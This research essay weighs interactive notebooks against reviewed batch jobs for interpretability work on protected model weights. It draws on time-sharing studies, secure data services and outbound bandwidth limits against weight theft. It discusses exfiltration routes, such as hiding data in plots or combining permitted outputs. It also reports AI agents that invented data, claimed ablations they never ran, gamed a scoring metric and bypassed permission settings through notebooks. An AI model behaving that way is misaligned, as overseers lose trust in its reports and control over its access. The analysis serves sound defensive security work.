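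One of the ten, Smith (1967), didn't involve time-sharing. It compared ordinary batch with "instant" batch, which returned results quickly but allowed no interaction while a program ran. Ordinary batch took 1.2 times as many working hours as instant batch, the same ratio as the median for the whole table. This is only one small comparison, but it suggests that a short turnaround could provide much of the benefit without a live session.

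Reaser and Carrow gave the table little weight because the tasks were short academic exercises. They evaluated time-sharing on ordinary work at the US Army Computer Systems Command, where programmers developed and maintained the Army's software. Over three months in 1974, they collected data on 51 jobs, 24 done in batch and 27 with a new time-sharing system. Programmers spent 0.94 hours per line of code in batch and 0.46 with time-sharing. Even with the extra equipment, the cost per line fell from $11.95 to $7.52. Both differences were significant only at the 10 percent level.

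Batch programmers spent almost 16 percent of their time on unproductive activities such as walking to the computer centre. Removing that time would reduce their figure to about 0.79 hours per line, so it explains only part of the gap. The jobs also differed between the two modes, and some programmers chose the mode according to the job and its urgency. If the interactive jobs were easier, the comparison overstates the benefit of time-sharing. Lines of code are also a crude measure of output.

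The programmers' habits may be more informative than the averages. About seven people shared each terminal, and at busy times the system could take several minutes to carry out a command. Interactive debugging sometimes took as long as running a background job. Programmers therefore usually edited a program at the terminal, submitted it as a background job and did something else until it finished, which freed the terminal for a colleague. They made little use of the interactive debugging software that the Army had bought, partly because colleagues disapproved of anyone who occupied a terminal for long.

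Much of what Reaser and Carrow counted as interactive programming was therefore quick batch processing with a convenient editor. The Army programmers readily gave up live execution when a background job was just as fast. But they could do so because they were able to submit jobs themselves, without having their code approved.

### Solving problems instead of debugging programs

Of these experiments, Gold's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is the closest to interpretability research, in which people write code to learn about a model. *Time-sharing and batch-processing* (Gold, 1969) studied people who used a computer to help solve a problem and make decisions, not to produce a program. The time-sharing users performed much better than the batch users at about the same total cost. Gold saw signs that the time-sharing users would have cost significantly less if they had stopped once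 they matched the batch users' performance.

In Sackman's table, Gold's time-sharing users had an advantage of only 1.2 to 1 in working hours, and they used 5.7 times as much computer time. The main benefit of time-sharing was better answers, which working hours don't measure. Debugging experiments can't show such a benefit, because timing ends when a program passes its tests.

A large teaching experiment at the US Air Force Academy also suggests that the type of problem matters. *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973) summarises results from 415 cadets who worked on 12 standard problems with the same computer and programming language. The batch and time-sharing groups took the same elapsed time, and the batch group needed fewer runs. Batch was easier for beginners with well-defined problems, whereas time-sharing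 was easier for more skilled users with open-ended ones. Interpretability researchers exploring a model are much more like the skilled users with open-ended problems.

In *Initial Experiments on the Effects of System Delay on On-Line Problem-Solving* (1969), Morfield, Wiesen and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory varied the delay itself, which Sackman's group hadn't done. They made users wait from about one second to 100 seconds for each result, then subtracted the waiting time from the total to see whether people used the delays to think or were disrupted by them.

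One of their tasks resembles interpretability on a very small scale. The computer displayed two input signals and the output that a hidden network had produced from them. The network applied one of eight operations to each input, then either multiplied or averaged the results. The user had to identify both operations and how their results were combined, out of 128 possibilities (8 × 8 × 2). Users typically guessed one operation from the shape of the curves, undid the multiplication or averaging, and checked whether what remained matched one of the eight operations.

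In this task, longer delays increased the time people needed, even after the researchers subtracted the time spent waiting. The same happened with a set of 16 varied problems that resembled real scientific computing. Delays reduced the time excluding waiting only in a simple task, where users bent a line on the screen until it fitted between two curves. In that task, users could plan and often type the next command while they waited.

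The users also didn't reliably compensate for slower results by requesting fewer of them. In the hidden-network task, the number of requests hardly depended on the delay. In the varied problems, it peaked at a delay of 10 seconds, but Morfield and colleagues couldn't explain this peak and doubted it was real. However, the only subjects were the four researchers, and nobody waited longer than two minutes for a result. Someone who expects to wait two days has a much stronger reason to plan.

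### Forced pauses at RAND

Gold had also suggested that people might do better if the computer made them stop and think after each result, because they might then spend more time on overall strategy and less on small adjustments. *Computer Systems Analysis Methodology* (Boehm, 1970) describes a test of this idea at RAND. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, had two hours to choose sites for three emergency hospitals on a city map and set rules for when ambulances should use the freeways. They aimed for the shortest average response time, with no journey longer than 12 minutes. The computer calculated the response times for each plan they tried.

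Four people could submit a new plan whenever they liked. After each result, other groups of four had to wait five minutes, eight minutes, or a varying period that averaged five minutes. Members of the last group could submit at any time, but the researchers asked them to do so as rarely as possible.

The group with a five-minute pause found better solutions than the group with free access, and the group whose pause varied did almost as well. People with an eight-minute pause did worse than those with a five-minute pause, and the more experienced among them did worse than expected for their experience. The group that held back voluntarily came close to the free-access group's results with half as many attempts. The differences between groups were significant at the 2.5 percent level, despite the small number of participants.

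Participants generally disliked the restrictions, even in groups that performed well. *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971), the full report on the experiment, adds that some users felt the system pressed them to respond too soon. It warns that people's liking for a system doesn't necessarily show that it makes them more effective. Likewise, Garçon's popularity among Anthropic's researchers doesn't show how much more they discovered because of it.

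The experiment challenges the idea that faster is always better, but it only weakly supports a review queue. The RAND participants saw each result before the pause began, so they had something new to think about, whereas a researcher whose script is waiting for approval has no new result yet. A company that wanted people to think between experiments could program a five-minute pause into a notebook without reviewing any code.

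### How far these results apply to interpretability

These experiments measured debugging, which security rules needn't slow down because researchers can debug their scripts on a stand-in model. Delays on the protected model matter mainly later, when a correct script returns an unexpected result. None of the programmers in these studies faced that situation, because they knew what a correct program should do and had test inputs to check it.

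Even the more open problems had clear goals. The RAND participants could compare any two plans by their average response times, and the Lincoln users knew all 128 possible answers before they began. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar attention head has neither a score to improve nor a complete list of what the head might do. Results from Gold and the Air Force Academy suggest that interactivity becomes more valuable as problems become less well defined. If that trend continues, the median of 1.2 to 1 understates the benefit for this kind of exploration, but none of these experiments tested it.

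The delays also differ greatly in scale. In the main debugging experiment, recompiling a program interactively took 10 to 15 minutes, so a two-hour turnaround took only about ten times as long. A review that takes two working days takes almost 6,000 times as long as a notebook command that runs in 10 seconds. If each of the roughly eight waits that separated the two modes on Algebra had lasted two working days, they would have added 16 working days instead of two. Researchers could spend some of that time on other projects and so lose fewer working hours, but they would still get the answer 16 working days later, which matters for a safety audit with a deadline.

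The programmers in these studies didn't need approval to run their code. The staff who ran the simulated batch jobs followed the programmers' instructions without judging whether the code was safe. A reviewer can reject a script or ask for changes, which makes the wait longer and less predictable. The participants were also all people, and AI agents that work in notebooks may handle delays differently.

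The Army programmers' preference for background jobs is probably the most useful result for someone designing a secure system. They gave up live execution when they could submit a job in moments and get the result about as quickly. Similarly, a researcher who already knows which calculation to run next could have much less reason to want a notebook if an automatic check approved scripts within a few minutes.

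## Evidence from today's research tools and secure data services

Those experiments studied people, but AI agents now do part of the work in interpretability. An agent here is a language model that writes code, runs it and decides what to try next. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes what the company learned from using agents for several months in 2025. The biggest lesson was to give an agent a live notebook.

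### Agents with a live notebook

Most coding agents write a script and run it from the beginning each time. A script for studying a large model first imports software and loads the weights, which can take minutes. If the next line contains a trivial mistake, the run stops, and the agent has to load everything again to test a correction. In a notebook, the agent only has to rerun the few lines that failed. If loading takes five minutes and an analysis needs 12 attempts, loading takes an hour in total with scripts and five minutes with a notebook.

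Goodfire found agents "far more effective" at experiments when they worked this way. The company's agent, Scribe, was asked to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and with only that open-ended request it rediscovered one that human researchers had published. In another trial, it found a way to reduce an image model's memorisation by pruning its weights, which an interface limited to activations wouldn't have allowed.

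This is one company's experience, and Goodfire published no measurements of how much the notebook helped. It compared the notebook with scripts that the agent could run at any time. With reviewed batch jobs, every correction would have to wait for approval, so the notebook's advantage should be larger. But the benefits Goodfire describes come mainly from keeping the model loaded and being able to fix errors quickly, and neither requires raw weight access. A remote service that keeps models loaded, such as the one NNsight uses, avoids reloading them as well. Goodfire also warns that an agent that can run code in a notebook can bypass the permission settings that restrict it elsewhere.

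### An agent with fixed tools

Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving their agent a notebook but decided against it. Their project, part of the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, used the agent to explain features of Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder had split the residual stream at layer 20 into about 16,000 features, and the agent had to describe in a sentence or two when each one was active.

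An existing program, Delphi, already does this in one step by showing a language model some texts in which the feature is active and asking it for the pattern. When Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 of Delphi's explanations by hand, 19 had serious faults. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others described the input when the feature was about predicting the next word.

The new agent could look up examples of strong and weak activity, test a hypothesis on sentences it wrote, and strengthen or weaken a feature while the model produced text. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, which didn't activate the feature, and concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

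Parkhamchuk and Payne preferred fixed tools partly because of cost. The agent already cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,000 to $28,000 for the whole layer, and they expected an agent that wrote its own code to be slower and more expensive. Tool calls also left a record that people could easily read and debug. To fix the faults they were targeting, they needed particular kinds of evidence, not arbitrary calculations.

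One study compared how well an agent, Delphi and human experts explained 27 features. The experts could test prompts and change features on the website Neuronpedia. Each explanation's score depended on how well a language model could use it to predict which sentences, and which tokens within them, would activate the feature.

| Source of the explanation | Score on sentences | Score on tokens | Average, including a third measure |
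|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, in one step | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent with fixed tools | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne don't trust this ranking, because the scoring penalised careful explanations. One expert's explanation said that a feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59 percent on sentences. Delphi's explanation mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5 percent. A feature's strongest activations often fit a simple pattern, but more than 98 percent of its activity is weaker and less consistent. An explanation that covers all of this activity needs qualifications, which make it harder for the scoring model to apply.

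The scoring also distorted the agent's behaviour. On one feature, it reworded its explanation 45 times seeking a 2 percent improvement, without investigating further. It rarely used the tool for strengthening features because the results didn't raise its score. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves are also a limit, because many have no clean one-sentence description.

Since they never ran a notebook version, their scores don't show what the agent lost by not having one. The project shows that researchers may choose a narrow interface for reasons unrelated to security, at least when they ask the same question about thousands of features and know what evidence will answer it. Scribe's open-ended request met neither condition. A direct comparison would be easy to run with *Seer*, a free library for interpretability agents that can give the agent either a full notebook or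 only the functions the researcher has chosen.

### Sending code to confidential records

Statistical agencies have much longer experience with research in which the researcher never holds the data. They keep detailed records of people's incomes, jobs and health, which they can't hand out freely. At several agencies, researchers submit a program, and the agency runs it on the records and returns only the results.

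LIS, the data centre of the Luxembourg Income Study, does this through a system called LISSY. Researchers write programs in one of four common statistical languages and usually get results within a couple of minutes. This is possible because software does the routine checks, both before a program runs and on its output. LIS tells users that commands that could print individual records trigger an alert, and that a person then reviews the job, which takes longer. LISSY also holds back unusually long output.

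Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) used to have staff copy emailed scripts onto an isolated network by hand. In 2015 it introduced JoSuA, a web application for submitting jobs, which Eberle, Müller and Heining (2016), in *A Modern Job Submission Application to Access IAB's Confidential Administrative and Survey Research Data*, describe. Researchers choose between two modes:

- In internal mode, software censors the output and displays it as images. Researchers can use these to develop their analysis but can't download them.
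- In publication mode, a member of staff checks the output, and the researcher can then download it.

About 85 percent of jobs used internal mode in 2016, and Dummert (2022) gives the same share six years later. The number of jobs rose from about 150 a month in 2014 to 700 in 2016, but the time staff spent on checking fell from 120 hours in the first quarter of 2015 to 90 hours a year later. At an average of 16 minutes each, manual checks of all 2,100 jobs in a quarter would have taken about 560 hours.

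JoSuA is still less convenient than a notebook. According to *How to use JoSuA*, published by the research data centre (FDZ) at the IAB, internal results usually arrive within minutes but can take several hours when the system is busy. Each project may submit nine internal jobs a day and eight publication jobs a month, and users should wait for one job to finish before sending the next. A job that crashes because of a programming error counts towards the limit, according to the FDZ's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)*. Researchers therefore have good reason to try their scripts on test data first.

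### Two days for a ten-minute check

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, has published the most detailed figures on human review. *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England* explains that researchers develop their code on dummy data. The platform then runs the code on the real records. Researchers can view the first results inside the secure environment, but two trained checkers must approve anything they want to take out.

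The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests from July 2021 to October 2022. The checkers answered 49 percent within two days and 91 percent within seven. They also timed their work on 75 of the later requests, of which about 55 percent took less than ten minutes and 95 percent less than half an hour. If a ten-minute check comes back after two days, more than 99 percent of the turnaround time is waiting. The pattern had changed little by 2025, when the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reported that most checks take under 30 minutes and most requests come back in under seven days.

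A company reviewing interpretability scripts could therefore gain more from having a reviewer free when a script arrives than from faster reading. But each review may take far longer than ten minutes, because the reviewer has to decide whether unfamiliar code could be used to steal part of a model, while an OpenSAFELY checker looks for a few known risks in tables and graphs.

These figures measure the time to a first answer. A researcher whose output fails the check has to correct it and submit it again. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* breaks the rejections down by cause:

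| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts not rounded | About 30% |
| Too little explanation, including wrong file paths | About 25% |
| Small counts not properly hidden | About 20% |
| Underlying data missing | About 10% |
| File type not allowed | About 10% |

Software could catch several of these mistakes before a request joins the queue. Spotting a missing file or a forbidden file type doesn't require a trained checker, but either mistake can delay the researcher by another two days.

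*Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) reports the views of British researchers who work in secure data environments. Once they had access, they found the procedures for bringing material in and taking results out the most unclear and bureaucratic part of using these environments. They were also increasingly frustrated by the lack of computing power. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show how much research the procedures prevented.

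### Checking the output instead of the code

In all three services, people routinely review work only when results are about to leave the service or when software has flagged a job. The SL5 draft requires testing and a signature before any code runs on the weights. This difference largely explains why a JoSuA user can see the result of a new script within minutes, while a researcher under the draft might wait days.

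Statistical agencies can accept this because they mostly guard against carelessness. Their users are named researchers at approved institutions, bound by contracts whose penalties include permanent exclusion. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic censoring can never catch everything and that the contract has to cover the remaining risk. A contract wouldn't deter the state-backed attackers that the SL5 draft addresses, so a company couldn't safely copy JoSuA as it stands.

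The company could still copy the separation between viewing results and exporting them. A researcher in a secured room could see results on a screen inside the network, and a person would need to approve only what left the network. For routine scripts where only the settings change, this would be nearly as quick as using a notebook. For new code, it would be quick only if the company trusted an automatic check to decide whether the code could run.

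### Remote desktops and altered data

The IAB has since added a more interactive option, a remote desktop that lets researchers control a session on the institute's server from their own offices. In *Access to confidential data*, Dummert (2026) lists the drawbacks of the older arrangements, including "unproductive waiting times", travel costs and the lack of any direct view of the data during remote processing.

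German law treats seeing data on a screen as receiving it, so the institute shows researchers a partly falsified version. *Ein Remote-Desktop-Zugang zu amtlichen Mikrodaten in Deutschland* (vom Berge, Brenzel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institute randomly swaps the most sensitive entries between records. For example, a firm's district is swapped with another in the same federal state, which keeps results correct for whole states but not for districts. File names and variables match the original data exactly, so researchers can explore the altered records interactively and then submit the same script through JoSuA, which runs it on the real ones. They can export only the results of the JoSuA run.

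This resembles exploring on a stand-in model and then sending a reviewed job to the protected one, except that the altered records are much closer to the originals than a stand-in model is to the protected one. A company would struggle to produce anything similar from its weights. The institute can scramble the few columns that create most of the risk in a table of workers and leave the rest unchanged, but a model has no such columns. If the company scrambled only a few weights, a thief would still get most of the model, and scrambling many might destroy the circuits that researchers want to study.

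Germany's federal and state statistical offices chose to remove detail instead. Their remote desktop offers 47 of the 78 variables in a set of hospital records, and results from these are valid without a second run. They have left out their business statistics for now, because removing enough detail would have made the data useless for many research questions. Vom Berge and colleagues recommend the switch from job submission to this remote desktop particularly for people without advanced programming skills, because they can check at once whether their code works.

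None of this measures how much faster people work on a remote desktop. Ritchie writes in *Home and remote access* that letting researchers work from their institutions and homes has greatly increased productivity, with no evidence of greater risk. But this concerns where people work, and many of them had previously used interactive sessions in a secure room, so it provides little evidence about replacing job submission with interactive work.

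### Forty looks at a model

Even without such measurements, a simple calculation shows that the delay depends on the turnaround time and the number of rounds. Suppose an investigation takes 40 looks at a model. At one minute per look in a notebook, it takes 40 minutes. With a two-hour turnaround for each look, it takes 80 hours. If the researcher can group the looks into five planned rounds, each with the same turnaround, it takes 10 hours.

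The total wait is the number of rounds that must run one after another, multiplied by the turnaround time. The number of looks and the speed of the calculation hardly matter. For 40 rounds, a faster chip would save at most 40 minutes of the 80 hours, while a five-minute turnaround would cut the total to 3 hours and 20 minutes. With a two-day review, 40 rounds take 80 working days and five rounds take ten.

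Grouping works only if the researcher can plan all eight looks before seeing any results. If each look depends on the result of the one before, the researcher has to submit every continuation that might be needed. The following table is based on four reasonable next steps after each result, as in the earlier example, with a person judging the results at the end of each round.

| Steps covered by one round | Looks needed in each round | Number of rounds | Total wait |
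|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 80 hours |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 40 hours |
| 4 | 85 | 10 | 20 hours |
| 8 | 21,845 | 5 | 10 hours |

A researcher can easily plan two steps ahead, which halves the wait, but can't realistically plan eight steps ahead unless most of the possible results would lead to the same next step. The 10-hour figure therefore suits an established method, where the researcher knows most of the checks beforehand, and the 80-hour figure suits exploration. The time-sharing experiments suggest that debugging may need fewer rounds than either.

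Limits on the number of jobs can matter more than turnaround time. JoSuA may return an internal result in five minutes, but at nine jobs a day, 40 jobs that each depend on the previous result take five days. In publication mode, at eight jobs a month, they would take five months.

### Many agents waiting at once

A company with many AI agents can start another investigation while the first one waits. An investigation that takes 80 hours through the queue takes 120 times as long as one in a notebook, but 120 agents working on separate questions would finish as many investigations per week as a single agent with a notebook. If each question can be investigated in five planned rounds, 15 agents are enough to match that rate.

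Waiting costs little if the agents don't keep hardware reserved while they wait. *Seer* gives a price of $1 to $2 an hour for a common type of AI chip, so an agent that reserved one through 80 hours of waiting would spend $80 to $160. A batch job avoids this cost because it frees the chip when it ends.

The limit is then the reviewers' time. The 120 agents would submit 60 scripts an hour, which would keep ten reviewers constantly busy at ten minutes per script. If each investigation took five rounds, the reviewers would receive only seven or eight scripts an hour, though each would be longer. The existing services couldn't handle that volume under their present rules, because LIS and the IAB both ask users to wait for one job to come back before they submit another.

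People also have to check what the agents conclude. Goodfire calls this the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents, and Tan makes the same point in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none. Goodfire's agents sometimes invented data when a bug blocked them, or mistook an error for a breakthrough. A researcher who needed two hours to check each investigation could check four investigations a day. If the queue runs day and night, 14 agents would finish enough investigations to fill that researcher's time. Giving the agents notebooks would produce more results, but the researcher could not check any more of them.

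However, extra agents don't shorten a single chain of questions. An audit that depends on 40 successive answers still takes 80 hours, however many agents the company has. Agents can cut this to 20 hours by writing all 85 looks that cover the next four steps in advance, which few people would do by hand. Reviewers would then have to approve 850 looks instead of 40.

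## How much of the weights an interactive session gives away

Delays like these are worth accepting only if a faster arrangement would put the weights at risk. The three views differ on whether a session can be both interactive and safe. Part of this disagreement is about how much data a session has to send out, an amount that is easy to estimate.

### What an outbound limit guarantees

Suppose the machines that hold a model can send out at most 100 MB a day, and a thief receives all of it. A message of n bits can take 2ⁿ different values, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possible sets of weights. A day's output of 800 million bits is far too little to specify a 2 TB model (16 trillion bits), whatever code ran on the machines and whoever wrote it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal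 more than 10 GB of anything.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had described such limits two years earlier in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He estimated a chance of about 25 percent that they could cheaply force attackers to get past the data centre's physical security to extract the weights. He put the weaker claim, that restricting uploads and compressing the model's text would be a useful defence, at about 60 percent. The arithmetic is certain, so the doubt is presumably about building the limit and fitting normal traffic under it.

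The guarantee also depends on counting the data that leaves by every route. Thiergart and colleagues would send transfers above the limit on encrypted physical media, which a company would have to guard and count separately.

The secret must also be much larger than the limit. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Rinberg's blog post about the same research, considers a public model with a private 100 MB adapter. If the limit is 1 GB a day, an attacker could send out the whole adapter in 2.4 hours. An outbound limit would therefore give little protection to a company that has only lightly modified an open-weight model.

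### Limits at Anthropic

Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for the company's most capable models. The security systems can also block unusual traffic. Anthropic wants to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being caught. The company said that introducing the controls had forced it to find out how data flowed out of its systems.

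Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the same controls for "multi-terabyte" weights, along with a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access. It gives no figure for the limit. It also says these protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An interpretability researcher with a notebook on the protected model fits this definition, so Anthropic doesn't claim that its published measures solve the security officer's problem.

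An outbound limit doesn't require the fully isolated network that the SL5 draft describes. This matters because early discussions left Anthropic sceptical that isolated networks are feasible within the next one to two years, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026).

Research can also work under a much lower limit than a commercial service. In a post, Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB. A limit just high enough for that text would therefore let a thief take the model's weights in about a day. Text compresses better than weights do, so compressing it allows a lower limit. Rinberg and colleagues reduced chat text to about 9 percent of its original size with language models adapted to its topics. At that rate, the theft would take roughly eleven days.

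A research-only copy of the model doesn't have to serve customers, so a limit of 100 MB a day could be realistic. Thiergart and colleagues allow several weight enclaves if no network connects them directly. A company could therefore keep a research copy behind a low limit and a customer-facing copy behind a higher one, though it would have to guard both.

### The size of common results

Each link for a chosen token takes about 6 bytes, four for the other token's number and two for the score, so the 20 strongest links for "R" take 120 bytes. The table below compares this with other outputs, assuming two bytes per number and a residual stream width of 10,000.

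| Output | Size | Time to send at 100 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest links for one token | 120 bytes | 0.1 seconds |
| Thousand strongest links for one head | 10 kilobytes | 9 seconds |
| Full QK table for one head, with 50,000 tokens | 5 GB | 50 days |
| A million residual stream vectors | 20 GB | 200 days |
| The weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 TB | 55 years |
| 500 million residual stream vectors | 10 TB | 274 years |

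The 55 years come from Karvonen (2024), *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. Karvonen proposed having a language model check outgoing text and flag anything improbable. A company could let 100 MB of flagged data through every day, because at that rate moving all of GPT-4's weights, which Karvonen took to be 2 TB, would take 20,000 days. Karvonen noted that compression could shorten the time.

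Current models are similar in size. The published weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, compared with the 16 assumed in the table. Sending those weights at 100 MB a day would take 43 years.

The full QK table is much larger than the tokens' queries and keys, which take up only 26 MB, but it contains no more information because it is their product. It also largely determines the product of the head's query and key weights. Returning the full table therefore amounts to giving access to those weights, even if the company calls the file a set of attention scores.

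The query and key matrices themselves take up about 5 MB, so someone could send them out in less than 75 minutes under the same limit. An outbound limit therefore can't keep a single head secret, but it does protect the model as a whole, which is about 400,000 times larger than those two matrices.

### Why activations need more room than weights

Analysing weights often produces less output than recording activations. A limit of 100 MB a day would let a researcher export the thousand strongest links for each of 10,000 heads. The same limit would allow only 5,000 residual stream vectors, which cover one layer's activity on fewer than 4,000 words of text.

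Researchers commonly train sparse autoencoders on 500 million vectors or more, which at 10 TB is five times the size of the example model. The ratio is similar for a real model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives a width of 7,168, so 500 million vectors would fill about 7 TB, more than four times the size of the model's published weights. A limit loose enough to export that much data in a reasonable time would allow someone to export the whole model even sooner.

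This conflicts with an assumption in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues write that an outbound limit works only if the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a company otherwise needs different controls. One of their solutions is to keep data-heavy work inside the enclave. A researcher could train the sparse autoencoder there and export only the finished network. With 16,000 features, the network would be 640 MB and take a little over six days to transfer out.

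But any change to the training method would then need a review, even if the researchers never looked at a weight matrix. So giving researchers activations instead of weights doesn't automatically make their work easier to secure.

Some work on weights also produces large outputs, such as a full parameter decomposition or a search through raw matrices for odd patterns. At 2.56 MB per matrix, the limit would allow 39 attention matrices a day. That might be enough to study a few heads closely, but the company would be handing over those weights.

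### A day in a notebook

The amount of data an interactive session sends out depends mostly on what the researcher looks at. If a researcher generates a 50 KB plot image every three minutes for eight hours, the 160 plots add up to 8 MB, or 1/250,000 the size of a 2 TB model. Over 250 working days, the total is 2 GB, or 0.1% of the model's size.

Fifty researchers working this way would together send out 400 MB a day, which is four times the 100 MB limit and would add up to 5 percent of the model's size in a year. The company has to limit the total leaving the enclave, because one attacker could get around a per-person limit by using several accounts. The 100 MB limit would cover about 12 such researchers.

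It would also have to choose how the researcher sees the notebook. A remote desktop that streams video at one megabit per second sends 3.6 GB in eight hours, 36 times the daily limit of 100 MB. Sending only text and finished plots would avoid this. But if the limit were spread evenly over the day, the connection would carry 1.2 kilobytes a second, and each plot would take 43 seconds to arrive. A limiter that allowed short bursts but enforced the daily total could deliver each plot at once, though it would be more complicated than a connection that is always slow.

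AI agents could reduce the traffic further. An agent working inside the enclave could look at any number of plots and send out a written report of 5 kilobytes. The limit would allow 20,000 such reports a day, far more than people could read.

Almost none of these 8 MB would normally be weights, but a dishonest researcher could use a session of the same size to take at most 8 MB of them. The security team can also treat 8 MB as the normal level, so a researcher who suddenly sends ten times as much would stand out.

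### What a size limit leaves open

A limit on outbound data doesn't determine who may write code that runs on the machine holding the weights. Giving researchers a read-only copy would prevent much of the tampering that the limit can't stop, but their code could still interfere with a colleague's experiment. The code must also be unable to change the limit, which is a good reason for Thiergart and colleagues to require that hardware enforce it. If a program on the same machine enforced the limit, a flaw in that program could remove the protection.

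Permitted operations can also reveal more in combination than anyone intended. One list of 20 links reveals very little about a head. Lists for all 50,000 tokens take up 6 MB, slightly more than the head's query and key matrices. That is large enough that the lists could reveal the matrices completely, though they may not. A limit on outbound data still protects most of the model, whatever combination of operations someone uses. To protect individual heads as well, the company has to account for what each group of requests could reveal together.

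Somebody also has to check small outputs, because a size limit doesn't account for what the data contains. A 10-kilobyte file could hold a list of links or a description of an unpublished training method, and the description might be worth far more to a competitor. But people can't check everything in an interactive session. A check at OpenSAFELY typically takes ten minutes, and at that rate the 160 plots from one researcher's day would take almost 27 hours.

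Software can do more of this work if it can check the output against an expected result. For example, a second machine could repeat a known calculation and compare the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that checking a model's outputs can limit how fast data leaves undetected.

### Free code, listed operations and signed code

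A company has three main ways to handle these problems. It can let researchers run any code they type, as Anthropic's Garçon did. It can offer only a fixed list of operations, or it can accept only code that somebody has tested and signed. The table uses the same assumed outbound limit for all three.

| | Free code | Listed operations | Signed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what runs beside the weights | The researcher, while working | The security team, when it builds the service | A reviewer, for each new program |
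| Harmful combinations | Nobody can check them in advance | The team can test combinations and limit repeated requests | The reviewer can check one program, but needs records to compare it with others |
| Small outputs | Can have any form, so software has little to compare them with | Have a known form, and software can repeat the calculation | Should match the form described in the approved program |
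| Wait for a familiar calculation | Seconds | Seconds | Perhaps an hour, if the program is already approved |
| Wait for a new calculation | Seconds | Until the team adds it | Perhaps two working days |

If the hardware limit is reliable, neither free code nor signed code can release more than 100 MB a day. The danger that a session will copy out the whole model is therefore not enough on its own to justify banning notebooks. Better reasons are tampering, leaks of small secrets and the possibility that the limit has a flaw, in which case free code would leave the company with the least protection.

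Repeating a calculation on a second machine is also a weaker check on free code than on a listed operation. If a researcher's program hides data in a plot, the second machine will produce the same plot. The match shows that the first machine ran the program correctly, but not that the program was harmless. The security team already knows what a listed operation does, so a matching answer is much more reassuring.

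Signed code falls between these cases. A reviewer can read the whole program before it runs, but may miss something. Two programs that different reviewers approve months apart may reveal more together than either does alone. Signing therefore doesn't remove the need to keep a running total of what has been revealed.

A researcher can find out which words an attention head links as quickly with a list of approved operations as with a notebook, and the list is much easier to check. Letting researchers write their own code has a clear advantage only when the next question needs a calculation that nobody has approved. For those cases, a company could let a small number of users run their own code on a read-only copy of the weights, with a hardware limit on output. It would then be relying on those users, and on its own limiter, to protect any secret small enough to fit into a day's output.
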